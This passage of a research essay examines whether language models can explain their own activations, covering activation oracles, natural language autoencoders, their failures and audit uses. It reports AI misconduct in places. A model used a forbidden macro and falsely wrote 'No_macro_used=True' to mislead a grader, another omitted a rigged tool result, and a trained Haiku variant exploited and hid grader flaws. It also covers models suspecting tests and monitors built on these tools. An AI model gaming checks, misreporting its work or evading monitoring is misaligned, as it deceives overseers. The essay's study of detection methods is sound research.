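The explainer has three tasks. In the first, it receives a direction in the target's activations and describes the text that activates it. For a direction that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". In the second, the researchers replace some of the target's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer predicts whether the target's answer will change, and to what. In the third, they remove a hint from a multiple-choice question,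 and the explainer again predicts the effect on the answer.

The table gives results for the first task, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. The features are directions that an existing tool had extracted and labelled, and the first score measures how well the explainer's description matched the label. For the other two scores, a separate model used the description to predict where in a text the direction would be active. Each of these scores is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100.

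| Explainer | Labelled features | Whole activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random translation | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned translation | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
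| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The target model explained its own workings better than Qwen or the much larger Llama explained them, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, explained them equally well. If the advantage came from being the same model as the target, Llama 3 8B should have done worse.

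The results for the 70-billion-parameter model suggest a different explanation. Its activations are longer lists of numbers than the target's, so it needs a translation between the two formats. The researchers trained this translation from a random start in one version, and in another they first adjusted it so that the two models' activations for the same text lined up. The initial alignment closed about five-sixths of the gap to the target on labelled features, just over half on whole activations and about two-fifths on differences. Part of the "privileged access" may therefore be a shared coordinate system. A model can read its own activations easily because it already uses the same directions for the same things, and another model can do nearly as well once the directions are lined up. The remaining gap could be due to an imperfect translation or to something only the target has.

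Familiarity with the format is still useful in practice. After training on 0.8% of the features, Llama 3.1 8B had reached 71% of its final score on labelled features, while Qwen had reached 35% of its own.

For the other two tasks, the main target was Qwen3 8B. After training, it predicted the full result correctly in 64.0% of the activation swaps, compared with 54.1% for a Llama explainer with the same training. The gap was wider on the hint task, where Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%. Before training, Qwen scored 5.0% on activation swaps and 8.9% on hints.

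Qwen's advantage on hints doesn't require it to observe how the hint influenced it. To predict what it would answer without the hint, Qwen can silently answer the question, making the same mistakes it would normally make, whereas Llama has to guess those mistakes. This self-simulation may also explain the results in *Looking Inward*. Simulating the long responses that Karvonen and colleagues studied would be much harder, which may be why they found no advantage for self-trained models.

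The answer key for the first task contains errors, so agreement with it is a limited measure of truth. When Li and colleagues scored the existing labels in the key by how well they predicted the features' activity, the labels got 43.3 and Llama's own descriptions got 45.1. The keys for the other tasks are more reliable because they record what the target model did after an intervention.

This work shows self-explanation only in a loose sense. Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed and trained a copy to explain it, so the trained explainer differed slightly from the model it explained. They also gave the explainer the activation as an input, whereas an agent explaining itself during a task would have to find the relevant activation on its own.

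### Answers known from the text

Other researchers train a model to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" A separate paper by Karvonen and colleagues named such models activation oracles. The correct answers usually come from the text that produced the activation. For example, if that text included an instruction to talk about quantum mechanics, the correct answer to a question about the topic is "quantum mechanics."

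A good score shows that the oracle can recover facts about the text, but it may be weak evidence about the model's processing. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models can solve the standard tests for such tools without access to the target's internals.

The wording of a question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed their scores by up to 10%. The oracles also gave confident but fabricated answers. When asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated story about users choosing a memorable brand name. The researchers used a small, narrow set of training questions, which probably made both problems worse.

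### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a method that needs neither a question nor an answer key. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation h in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If its attempt is ĥ and the average activation is h̄,

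variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a closer match and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

This doesn't work from scratch, because a verbalizer that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus passages of text and asked what a model reading each one would be thinking about at the end. The autoencoders explained 30% to 40% of the variance after this stage and 60% to 80% after the main training. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial style helped keep the descriptions readable.

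The two parts could have developed a private code, so the researchers tested for one by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

The descriptions are often wrong, however. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, reports that in the version for Claude Opus 4.6, the passage being described supported 64% of claims about its general theme but only 24% of claims about specific details. A description of a passage on Korean history might correctly mention the dynasty but name a source that the passage never cites. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They advise reading for themes that recur across neighbouring words and checking important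 findings by other means.

### What the descriptions found in audits

Two of the audit cases involve false or incomplete reports by an agent. In one, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. Researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that, and a circuit trace supported this account. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

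In the other case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then included the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The script alone shows that the statement was false. The descriptions added a possible reason by mentioning a grader and characterizing the line as a way to mislead it.

A third case led to a discovery the researchers could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model wrote any of it, as if the model had decided that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

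Anthropic also uses the descriptions to estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. According to Anthropic, the descriptions showed signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in 16% of tests for destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking about tests, and it generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic. However, the percentages are not reliable in absolute terms. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response.

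The researchers give two reasons for preferring the autoencoder to asking the model whether it thought it was in a test. A model that answers a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed, and it might not answer honestly. The verbalizer receives only a single activation, and its training gives it no reason to protect the target model. But the verbalizer is a full language model and can still infer things that the activation does not contain.

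Researchers know the truth about a model's behavior when they have trained that behavior into it. Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had trained to exploit known flaws in the model that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor using the autoencoder identified this motive in 12% to 15% of its attempts, even without access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3%.

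### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective is flawed because it rewards a description for identifying an activation, even if the description is wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts. The first states that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

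An experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, reported in the Alignment Forum post, supports the argument. It compared an autoencoder trained in the usual way with one that started from descriptions in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, even though a language model judged 99.3% of the second one's claims implausible. Training didn't make the normal autoencoder more truthful, since its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

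The researchers suggest that false descriptions work so well partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it was making things up. An autoencoder whose initial examples contained only the final paragraph of each description, which describes that last word, explained 67% of the variance. The rest of a description may contribute very little to the score.

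Training removes some kinds of false material. When the researchers started an autoencoder on descriptions that all ended with a call to destroy Carthage, it stopped writing that sentence within 100 training steps. The sentence was always the same, so it took up space without helping to identify any particular activation. A false claim that varies with the text can survive training because it does help identify the activation. The small autoencoders in these experiments were far less truthful than Anthropic's, but they explained more of the variance than the one for Opus 4.6 (70% against 61%), so variance explained is a poor guide to which autoencoder to believe.

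The best evidence that a description captures what an internal state does comes from editing the description and testing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and a user message asking for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of one activation, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. The original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

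Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but reply that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so it may act much like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. The model would respond to it whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the prompt or a leaning towards even numbers.

They are right that a good reconstruction does not verify an explanation, but they go too far in concluding that independent checks are unavailable for the cases that matter most, such as hidden objectives. They themselves propose editing the part of a description that claims a purpose, and marking that claim as unverified if the reconstruction does not change. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. This test would be imperfect for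 the reason they give, but it could expose a false claim about a hidden objective.

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that tools that translate internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Compute also limits the published method, which generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes.

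### Access, willingness or expected answers

Training could improve a model's self-reports in at least three ways. It could bring information to the part of the computation that writes the report, as seems to happen when a planted preference becomes available in earlier layers. It could make the model more willing to report information it could already access, as training on confessions appears to do. Or it could teach the model which answers are usually marked correct.

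The results above differ in how well models described themselves before training. In Li and colleagues' experiment, an untrained Llama scored 43.3 on whole activations with the best of five attempts, and training raised this only to 49.7, so the model already had much of the ability. Qwen, asked before training to predict how hints would affect its answers, predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen questions on which about half of the answers changed. Qwen may have habitually denied being influenced, or it may have lacked access to its own workings, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

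Two tests would help separate the three possibilities. Both need facts that the text does not reveal, such as random weights or altered activations.

| Test | Training added access | Training added willingness | Training taught expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, make the model choose between specific answers, with no option to deny or decline | Near chance | Well above chance | Near chance |
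| After training, change the internal state and leave the text alone | Report changes to match | Report changes to match | Report stays the same |

The second test would also reveal when a model is reciting a stored fact. Suppose a model has learned Macbeth's weights, and an experimenter then steers it to care much more about noise when it chooses a condo. If it keeps reporting the old weights, it is reciting what it learned about Macbeth. The experimenter would also need the controls from the injection experiments, to check that the steering vector doesn't merely supply the word "noise".

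A model that passes both tests may still have learned only a narrow skill. Ferrara's trained model classified every altered and unaltered run correctly, but Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may build a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general capacity. The held-out questions should therefore differ in kind from the training questions. Plunkett and colleagues tested new characters and preferences that had not been planted, but every test used weighted choices between two options.

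A stricter experiment would train a model to report its decision weights, then ask it whether a professor's opinion had changed its answer to a history question. Researchers could check the report by running the history question many times with and without the opinion. They should also give a second model the same amount of training on the first model's behaviour and ask it the same questions about the first model. The comparison would be fairest if the two models were closely related. Even without special training, models' own explanations help predictors slightly more than substitute explanations do, so the trained model would have to increase that advantage.
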